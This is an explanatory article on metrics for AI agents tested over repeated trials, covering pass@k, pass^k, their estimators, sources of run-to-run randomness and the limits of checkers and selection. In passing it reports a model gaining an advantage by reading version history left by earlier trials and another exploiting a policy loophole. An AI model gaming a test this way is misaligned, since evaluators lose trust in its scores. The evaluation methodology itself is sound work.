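# Pass@k, maximum-progress and area-under-curve metrics for AI agents tested over repeated trials

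## Why the same agent scores differently from run to run

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Researchers and developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking each one. The same agent can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, even when neither the agent nor the problem has changed. Evaluators therefore run each problem several times and summarize the results with a metric. Mean success is the average chance that one attempt works. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k work. For problems with intermediate steps, maximum progress is how far the best of k attempts got, and the area under the progress curve (AUC) is higher when the agent makes that progress earlier. Agents can rank differently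 depending on the metric, even when the runs are the same.

### A flight change, from request to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customer-service work. In one case, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's agent for a different flight. The airline's written policy forbids flight changes on basic economy reservations, so the agent has to refuse, but it can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one if the cancellation rules allow that. The agent has tools for looking up reservations, searching for flights, and booking, changing or cancelling a trip. The tool that changes flights does not check the policy, so if the agent overlooks the rule and makes the forbidden change, the database will accept it.

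The *agent* here is the language model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The *task* is this one customer's problem, along with the rule for deciding whether the agent solved it. A *trial* is one complete run of the agent on the task, and its *trajectory* is the full, ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The *grader* is the procedure that assigns a mark to a finished trial. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "instance" for a task and "sample" for a trial, and other authors use "run" or "attempt".

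Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends starting each trial in a clean environment, because leftover files or cached data can make the results of different trials depend on each other.

The τ-bench grader compares the final database with the one end state that the task allows, regardless of the steps the agent took. It checks the database because an agent can announce a booking that does not exist. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, and a trial succeeds only if both checks pass. Any success rate measures how often an agent satisfies a particular grader, and this one can be wrong in both directions. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task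 in τ2-bench, the successor benchmark, after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the official solution.

### Where the randomness enters

Most of the deliberate randomness comes from the way language models write. A model produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

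q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here q_i is the probability of token i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. The software then draws one token at random using these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a support agent has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate to a human, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. With the paper's scores and T = 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so more than a third of trials would open with something other than the lookup. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the lookup's probability to 87%. At T = 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

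A simulated customer also adds randomness. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer by following an instruction hidden from the agent. In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues set that model's temperature to 1.0 and the agent's to 0.0. The database tools are deterministic, so nearly all the intended variation between trials of one task comes from the customer, who may volunteer a reservation number in one trial and wait for the agent to ask in another. It is doubtful that real customers would vary in the same way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) put people in the customer's role on the same benchmark to measure how their behaviour diverged from the simulator's, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. An agent's success rate on such a benchmark therefore measures its performance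 with that particular simulator.

Other agents use tools whose results vary between trials. A web page changes, a database gains a row, or a service responds so slowly that the scaffold times out and retries. The scaffold may also retrieve different documents, so the model receives a different input from the start. Hydari and Iqbal stress that fixing the random seed controls only how tokens are sampled. To repeat a trial exactly, an evaluator would also have to freeze or replay everything the agent reads.

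Even at temperature 0 and with frozen tools, repeated trials often differ because computers round numbers. Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to the servers that run the models. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. The company asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company replaced the routines involved with versions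 whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased generation time from 26 to 42 seconds.

Rounding matters most where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model on one hardware set-up gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so its choice changed. The paper tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the set has only 30 problems and each is worth more than 3 points. On a 500-problem set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Using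 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation on both sets.

Rounding also shifts token probabilities when the temperature is above 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the shift is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The size of the effect is similar from model to model, so it seems to add noise to every agent's scores rather than make some agents more erratic than others.

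### How one token changes the outcome

In ordinary chat, a different token often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can change what the agent does, because the scaffold interprets the model's text as an instruction. Once two trials differ in one token, the model continues from two different texts. If the difference reaches a tool call, the tool returns a different result, which becomes part of the model's input for its next decision. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that queries a database for customers whose status is "active" in one trial, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few characters but can return quite different lists.

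*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two trials in which an agent was asked to add a feature to Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. The agent ran at temperature 0, and its first 93 tokens were the same in both trials. At token 94, it began a plan to search for the component in one trial and a plan to check Django's source code in the other. In the first trial, the agent then searched inside one file whose location it had assumed. It found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more widely, and solved the task.

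It is normal for two trials of the same agent to diverge early. For one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues examined, the median first difference between two trials came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Across their experiment, the score from a single run of the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings.

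The Django pair was chosen as an illustration, though, so it doesn't show how often an early split changes the result. Many splits must be harmless. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and the τ-bench grader accepts any conversation that leaves the database in the right state. The second trial also had many later chances to go wrong, so the split at token 94 does not fully explain its result. For measurement, it matters that these differences change the result on some tasks but not on others. An agent may book a simple one-way trip correctly however the conversation runs, but handle the basic economy request correctly only when something prompts it to consult the policy first.

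### The table of results

The results of repeated trials form a table with one column per task and one row per trial. The invented example below shows an airline agent on four tasks, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| | Change a basic economy flight | Book a one-way trip | Add a checked bag | Cancel an insured trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
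| Trial 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trial 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes (c) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

An evaluator who ran each task only once would have reported a score of 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on which row they happened to see.

In the table, *n* is the number of trials on a task, here 5, and *c* is the number of successes among them, shown for each task in the bottom row. The number of attempts a metric assumes is *k*, which need not equal *n*. For example, an evaluator can run ten trials of each task and then estimate the results for a user who makes three attempts. The per-task success probability, *p*, is the chance that one trial of this agent solves a given task.

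The table lists c/n, the observed success rate, which is an estimate of p. Milletarì and Kundu explain that p is fixed but unknown for a given agent, task and grader, and that repeating the trial randomises the outcome without changing p. The estimate can be poor when n is small. The agent failed all five trials of the insured cancellation, but an agent with p = 0.2 would do that about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An agent with p = 0.8 would succeed in all five trials just as often. More trials narrow the range of plausible values for p. Yao and colleagues ran at least 40 trials of each of their 115 retail tasks with one agent and found that success rates varied widely between tasks.

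A cell can also hold a fraction between 0 and 1. Anthropic advises giving partial credit on tasks with several components, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. *Progress* is the share of a task's subgoals that the agent has achieved. τ-bench scores trials only as successes or failures, but one could divide the flight change into four subgoals: find the reservation, decline the forbidden change, cancel the booking and make the new one. A trial that stops after the cancellation fails the task with a final progress of 0.75.

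A cell can also hold the whole *progress curve*, which plots progress against turns, steps, tokens or time. If two trials both finish at 0.75, but one reaches it on turn 6 and the other on turn 25, only the curve shows the difference. The curve also includes the final value, which determines whether the trial succeeded when success means achieving every subgoal. But an evaluator who saves only successes and failures cannot recover progress later without going back to the trajectories.

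The most useful metric depends on how the agent will be used. An airline whose customers each get one conversation needs to know how often the agent succeeds. Mean success measures this for a single attempt, while pass^k is stricter and requires the agent to succeed on all k attempts. A programmer who can run ten attempts and keep whichever one passes the tests cares about the agent's best result, which pass@k and maximum progress measure. Someone who pays for every turn, or who has to stop the agent at a deadline, cares about how quickly it advances and can use AUC or progress per turn (final progress divided by the number of turns taken to reach it).

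The checked-bag column shows how much an agent's result can depend on what is measured. The agent usually fails that task, so its success rate is low, but it has solved the task once, so its best result is a success. The column contains only zeros and ones, so it doesn't show how quickly the agent reached the solution.

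## Pass@k and pass^k: definitions and estimators

Pass@k is the older of the two metrics. It comes from code generation, where researchers wanted to score a model's programs by whether they work rather than by how closely they resemble a reference solution. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turns pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. In each trial, the system could compile one program and run it on some test cases. The main metric was "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials. Combining the most probable translation of each line gave a correct program in about a quarter of cases, and allowing 100 trials raised the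 success rate to 44.7%.

Each of those trials used a new combination, and the better versions of the search used compiler errors to steer away from suspect lines. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit Kulal and colleagues with the metric, which they call pass@k, but they applied it to separate samples from a model given the same prompt each time. They tested Codex, OpenAI's model for writing Python, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems averaging 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

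Chen and colleagues saw repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers try an approach, find a bug and try again. Pass@k fits this process because failed attempts don't count against a model if another attempt succeeds. The choice of k also affects which sampling temperature developers should use. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one.

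Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, along with τ-bench, for tasks where failures matter, such as customer service. It measures whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time, even when the simulated conversation varies.

### From one task to a benchmark

Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance that k trials all fail is (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the chance that this does not happen:

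pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that k trials all succeed is

pass^k = p^k

When k = 1, both metrics equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 1 on any task the agent sometimes solves, and pass^k falls towards 0 on any task it sometimes fails. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines pass@k equivalently as the expected maximum of k scores that are each 0 or 1. Pass^k is the expected minimum of the same scores.

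For a benchmark of M tasks, where task i has success probability p_i, the metrics are averages over the tasks:

pass@k = (1/M) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

pass^k = (1/M) Σ_i p_i^k

The order of these steps matters, because putting an agent's published mean success into the one-task formula can give a result far from the true value. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which one Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In the table, these problems form a small benchmark with k = 10.

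| Problem | p | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | 100.0% | 34.9% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Decode a string with rotated groups of letters | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Average over the three problems | 35.8% | 63.1% | 11.6% |
| One-task formula applied to the average p | | 98.8% | 0.003% |

The last row describes a model with a 35.8% chance of solving each problem. Such a model would almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts, but would almost never succeed in all ten. Codex's successes are instead concentrated on the easy problem, where extra attempts add little because the first usually works. Extra attempts also rarely help on the hardest problem. An agent with uneven success rates across tasks therefore has a lower pass@k and a higher pass^k than an agent with the same mean success rate spread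 evenly.

The error can be just as large for real agents. In τ-bench's retail tasks, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a mean success rate of 61.2%. The one-task formula would give a pass^8 of about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%. The agent must have been almost certain to succeed on a sizeable group of tasks, because even at p = 0.8 the chance of eight straight successes is only 17%.

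The pooled calculation, mean success raised to the power k, gives the chance that the agent gets k requests all right when they are drawn at random from the benchmark's mix and each is tried once. An airline manager who wants to know how often the agent will get through eight unrelated customers without an error should use the 2% figure. Pass^8 applies when the same request comes up eight times.

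### Estimating the metrics by counting subsets

An evaluator estimates both metrics from n and c. Suppose an agent succeeded in 3 of 10 trials of a task. Ten trials contain 45 different pairs. Both trials succeeded in 3 of the pairs, both failed in 21, and 21 have one success and one failure. The estimate of pass^2 is the chance that both trials in a randomly chosen pair succeeded, which is 3/45, or 0.067. The estimate of pass@2 is the chance that at least one of them succeeded, which is 24/45, or 0.533.

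The same count works for any k. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a, the estimates for one task are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues published the pass@k formula, and Yao and colleagues added the corresponding formula for pass^k. Both require n to be at least k, because they involve choosing k of the n trials.

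These estimators are *unbiased*, meaning that if an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, the average of the estimates would equal the true value. Any two of the ten trials are independent, so the chance that both succeed is p². This is true of all 45 pairs, so the expected share of pairs with two successes is also p². The pairs overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average.

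Chen and colleagues prove the result for pass@k algebraically. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of k-trial subsets in which every trial fails is

Σ_i [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

where i runs over the possible numbers of successes, from 0 to n − k. The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Taking out a factor of (1 − p)^k then gives

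(1 − p)^k · Σ_i C(n − k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − k − i)

The remaining sum includes every probability in a binomial distribution with n − k trials, so it equals 1. This leaves (1 − p)^k, the true chance that k attempts all fail.

Computing the formula directly can cause numerical problems because the binomial coefficients can be very large. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100, and C(200, 100) has 59 digits. They avoid such numbers by multiplying out the ratio one term at a time. In the example with ten trials, the chance of drawing two failures is 7/10 × 6/9 = 0.467. The second fraction is 6/9 because the first draw leaves six failures among the nine remaining trials.

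The Python library scorio applies both formulas to each task and then averages the results. The same procedure gives the following estimates for the invented airline agent, with five trials per task.

| Task | Successes in 5 trials | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a basic economy flight | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Book a one-way trip | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Add a checked bag | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Cancel an insured trip | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
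| Average | 2.25 | 0.575 | 0.325 |

The agent's mean success rate is 45%. With two attempts, its chance of solving a task at least once rises to an estimated 57.5%, and its chance of solving it both times is about 32.5%.

In both formulas, n and c must count complete attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that set n to the number of test cases for a single program, and calls this a category error. The same mistake is possible with an agent's subgoals. A trial that achieves three of the four subgoals in a flight change counts as one failed attempt, not as three successes in four attempts.

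### Why plugging in the observed success rate is biased

A simpler method replaces p in the definitions with the observed success rate, c/n. With 3 successes in 10 trials, this *plug-in* estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, compared with 0.533 from counting pairs. For pass^2 it is 0.3² = 0.09, compared with 0.067.

Chen and colleagues, and Milletarì and Kundu, both explain the difference in terms of drawing trials with replacement. The plug-in estimate behaves as if the evaluator drew one of the ten trials, put it back and drew again. There are 100 ways to do this, and in 10 of them the evaluator draws the same trial twice, which always gives two successes or two failures. Of the 9 draws with two successes, 3 are a single success counted twice. The plug-in estimate therefore includes too many all-success and all-failure draws, which pushes pass^k up and pass@k down.

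For k = 2, the expected value of (c/n)² is p² + p(1 − p)/n, so the plug-in estimate of pass^2 is too high by p(1 − p)/n on average, and the estimate of pass@2 is too low by the same amount. If p is 0.3 and n is 10, the plug-in estimates average 0.111 for pass^2 (true value 0.09) and 0.489 for pass@2 (true value 0.51).

In a single experiment, the plug-in estimate can be closer to the true value than the unbiased one. If p is 0.3 and the agent succeeds in exactly 3 of 10 trials, the plug-in estimates are exactly right and the unbiased ones are slightly off. But the evaluator cannot know that this has happened. In other experiments the same agent might succeed once or five times, and across all of them the plug-in errors do not average to zero.

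This bias is opposite to the error from pooling tasks. Pooling ignores real differences in p between tasks, so it overstates pass@k and understates pass^k. The plug-in method keeps those differences but adds false ones, because tasks with the same p will differ in c/n by chance. It therefore understates pass@k and overstates pass^k.

The bias also makes scores depend on how many trials an evaluator ran. For the same agent with p = 0.3, the average plug-in estimate of pass@2 rises from 0.489 with 10 trials to 0.506 with 50. Chen and colleagues warn that results can seem better with more samples, and they find that the bias does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k.

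Some guides still present the plug-in formula as the definition of pass^k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer, gives the unbiased formula for pass@k but defines pass^k as (c/n)^k. In its example, an agent rebooks flights correctly in 70 of 100 attempts, which gives a pass^3 of 34.3%, close to the unbiased estimate of 33.9%. With 7 successes in 10 trials, however, the plug-in formula still gives 34.3%, while the unbiased estimate is 29.2%. For one task, p^k is a correct definition, and the problem arises only when c/n replaces p.

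### Running exactly k trials

When n = k, the only subset of k trials contains every trial. The pass@k estimate for a task is therefore 1 if any trial succeeded and 0 otherwise, while the pass^k estimate is 1 if every trial succeeded and 0 otherwise. When n = k = 1, both estimates equal the result of the single run. Most agent evaluations compute pass@1 this way, according to Bjarnason and colleagues.

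These all-or-nothing estimates are unbiased but noisy. For a task with p = 0.3, pass@2 is 0.51, but an evaluator who runs two trials will report either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.50. With ten trials, the evaluator can average over 45 pairs, and the standard deviation falls to 0.21. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the noise, but tasks are often expensive to write, and running more trials gets more information from each one.

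Estimating pass^k from exactly k trials poses another problem when k is large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. An agent built on the model Qwen3.8-27B had a mean success of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. The pass@20 is the share of tasks with at least one success, 453 of 507. The pass^20 appears to be a plug-in estimate. It can't be the share of tasks in which all 20 trials succeeded, because 55 tasks would be 10.85% and 56 would be 11.05%.

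There is a reasonable argument for using the plug-in formula when n = k = 20, because it separates agents that nearly always succeed from agents that never do. It gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.95^20, or about 0.36, while the unbiased estimator gives that task zero, the same score as a task with no successes. But the plug-in formula has a large upward bias here. For a task with p = 0.9, the true pass^20 is 0.12, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.26. A reader who takes the estimate as the chance of 20 straight successes will think the agent more reliable than it is. Running more than 20 trials would be safer, as would reporting pass^k for a smaller k, such as 5, where 20 trials are enough for the unbiased estimator to distinguish these tasks.

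### When an agent never succeeds

If an agent fails every trial of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is zero for every k that the data allow, although the true p may be well above zero, as with the insured cancellation. An agent with p = 0.1 has a true pass@10 of 65%, but in about 35% of ten-trial experiments it will fail every trial and get an estimate of zero. The estimator is still correct on average, because in the other 65% at least one trial succeeds and the estimate is 1. An evaluator should therefore treat the zero as one contribution to an average, not as a finding about that task.

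The largest per-trial success probability p that would produce n straight failures at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is 26% for 10 trials and about 1.5% for 200. Ten straight failures are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could solve a task given more attempts.

A model can fail a problem hundreds of times and still have some chance of solving it. Deng and colleagues call a problem "unsolvable" for a model if the model fails all k attempts, and they used k = 640 on 60 competition mathematics problems. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 640 about 53% of the time, so repeating the test could change the label. They report that additional sampling rarely finds new solutions once the sample is large enough, which suggests that such borderline problems are uncommon. But they also compare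 three related models and find that each training step makes some problems solvable and others unsolvable. Some of those changes could be due to chance if the problems are borderline.

Another approach is to estimate p with Bayesian statistics, which comb
 the trial results with a *prior*, an assumption about how plausible each value of p was before the trials. *Don’t Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, proposes replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates and intervals that show the remaining uncertainty. By default, scorio's Bayesian functions use a prior that treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After five failures in five trials, as in the insured cancellation, the estimate of p is 1/7, or 14%, and the estimate of pass@5 is 45% instead of zero.

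With so few trials, the 45% estimate depends heavily on the prior. The default prior treats a 90% success rate as no less likely than a 1% success rate, which is optimistic for a benchmark full of hard tasks. An evaluator who expected the agent to be unable to solve most tasks would choose a different prior and get a lower estimate.

The same caution applies to a perfect record. The airline agent booked the one-way trip in all five trials, so the unbiased estimate of pass^5 for that task is 100%, but the estimate with scorio's default prior is 55%.

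## What pass@k assumes about the attempts and the grader

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Treating pass@k as the value of having k attempts also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, that failed attempts do no harm, and that the grader passes only agents that can do the task. When these assumptions fail, pass@k usually makes an agent look more useful than it is.

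### Attempts that share the same conditions

Suppose the airline agent looks up reservations through an outside service. In half of all batches of trials, the service works normally and the agent completes the flight change with probability 0.9. In the other half, the service is overloaded and the probability is 0.1. The agent's mean success rate is 50%, but this average is misleading for a user who makes all k attempts in the same batch, because every attempt then has the same probability of success, either 0.9 or 0.1.

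| k | pass@k if p were always 0.5 | Actual pass@k | pass^k if p were always 0.5 | Actual pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% | 0.1% | 17.4% |

Attempts in the same batch share conditions, such as an overloaded service, so extra attempts help less than they would if the attempts were independent. Unbroken runs of success are also more common, because good conditions help every attempt in the batch.

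*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that the errors always go in these directions. Let ξ be the condition that the k trials share, p(ξ) the chance of success under that condition, and R the average of p(ξ). If the trials are independent once ξ is fixed, then

pass^k = E[p(ξ)^k] ≥ R^k

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p(ξ))^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^k

where E means the average over conditions. The proof uses Jensen's inequality: if a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Both p^k and (1 − p)^k bend upwards when k is 2 or more, and the two sides are equal only if p(ξ) never varies. The error from pooling tasks is the same inequality, with the task as the shared condition.

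In the paper, R comes from a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The intermediate states are things an agent does, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and a run ends when it reaches success or failure. Q is the matrix of probabilities of moving between intermediate states, and r lists the probability of moving from each one directly to success. R is the starting state's entry in (I − Q)⁻¹r, where (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each intermediate state before the run ends.

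The paper proposes using the gap between the measured pass^k and R^k to detect hidden links between trials. For k = 2, the gap equals the variance of p between batches. In the airline example, it is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

An evaluator has to compute this gap within a single task, because differences in difficulty between tasks also produce it. These differences may explain most of the gap in GPT-4o's τ-bench result. The evaluator also has to record which batch each trial belonged to. The totals n and c are not enough, because the unbiased estimate of pass^k computed from them is never larger than (c/n)^k. With the batches recorded, the evaluator can compare pairs of trials from the same batch with pairs from different batches. In the example, both trials succeed in 41% of same-batch pairs and 25% of different-batch pairs.

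The evidence for the method comes from seven sets of simulated runs, on which the fitted chains predicted the chance of success by each step to within 5.3 percentage points. These simulations provide little evidence about how large the gap is for real agents.

There are some signs that conditions vary between batches. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though the company did not measure the effect formally. It suggests running a benchmark at several times and on several days, which improves the estimate of mean success. But if each subset of trials mixes different days, the resulting pass@k applies to a user who also spreads attempts over different days. For a user who retries within a few minutes, the evaluator should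 draw each subset from one batch.

Some faults that make one attempt fail will make all later attempts fail too. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected faults into agents' tools and classified them by whether retrying can help. A new attempt can succeed after a brief timeout, but not after a service has suspended the agent's account.

Attempts can also affect one another directly, and then the inequalities may not hold. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Leaks like this raise the chance of success in later trials, so they inflate both pass@k and pass^k. An agent that remembers earlier attempts can also have a higher pass@k than the formula for independent attempts gives. Suppose only one of two approaches to a task works, and the agent picks between them at random. Two independent attempts succeed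 at least once 75% of the time, but an agent that remembers its failure and switches will always succeed by the second attempt.

### Choosing one of k outputs

On a coding benchmark, hidden tests show which of the k programs works, but a programmer with a new bug has no such tests and must choose which program to use. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the best-of-k score as a measure of coverage, "not a deployable selection rule".

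In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between pass@8 and the success rate of a single selected patch on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran their agent eight times on each issue, and each run produced a patch and its own tests. A selector then applied every run's tests to every patch and chose the patch with the best weighted score, or the shortest if there was a tie. At least one patch worked on 408 issues, for a pass@8 of 81.6%. The selected patch worked on 374, or 74.8%, about what a perfect selector would achieve with 2.2 attempts.

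All eight patches worked on 234 issues and none worked on 92, so the choice of patch mattered only on the other 174. On those, the selector picked a working patch about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for a random choice.

Other selectors also fall short of pass@k on the same benchmark. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) scored 16 patches per issue against a rubric, for each of two models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to choose among three patches, each from a different model. The table lists these results below that of Bahrami and colleagues and shows what share of the gap between an average attempt and pass@k each selector closed.

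| Model that wrote the patches | k | Average attempt | Selected attempt | pass@k | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Three different models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

More attempts do not necessarily solve the problem, because a checker that sometimes accepts wrong solutions puts a ceiling on success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, and s the chance that the checker accepts an attempt at all. If the user submits a random accepted attempt, or nothing when the checker rejects them all, the chance of submitting a correct one is

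(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^k]

The bracketed term is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and a/s is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The bracketed term approaches 1 as k grows, but a/s stays the same.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. On a task with p = 0.3, the probability a that an attempt is both correct and accepted is 0.3, and the probability s that it is accepted at all is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37. Success can therefore never exceed a/s, or about 81%. On a harder task with p = 0.05, the limit is about 34%.

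| p | k | pass@k | Submits a correct solution | Submits a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 97.2% | 80.3% | 18.7% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 100.0% | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 40.1% | 27.3% | 51.8% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 99.4% | 34.5% | 65.5% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already shown this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The study used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. In one false positive, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

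Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct submission 1 point and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though making an attempt carried no penalty. Easy tasks tend to pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong submission is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

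A checker's error rate also depends on the agent. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models were more often accepted, with rates on HumanEval from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because weaker models write more wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. An evaluator who changes the agent therefore needs to measure the checker's error rate again.

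Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, has a similar limit. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, more attempts make voting more likely to choose the wrong answer. In Iyengar's analysis of competition mathematics problems, voting over one model's answers stayed near 43% while pass@k reached 98%.

Checkers can also reject correct work. With a single attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, filtering patches through a language model lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other patch to submit when the filter rejected a correct one. More attempts can usually make up for this kind of error, unless the grader rejects every valid solution. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails in all of 100 trials is more likely to be broken than too hard. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected 96.12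 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the company fixed such faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%.

### Lucky guesses and unearned passes

When a task has few possible answers, an agent can eventually find the right one by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would have a pass@1 of 3.3%, a pass@10 of 29% and a pass@100 of 97%, and would almost certainly solve every problem within 8,192 attempts. The model may well have reasoned correctly on some of the problems, but we can't tell from its pass@8192.

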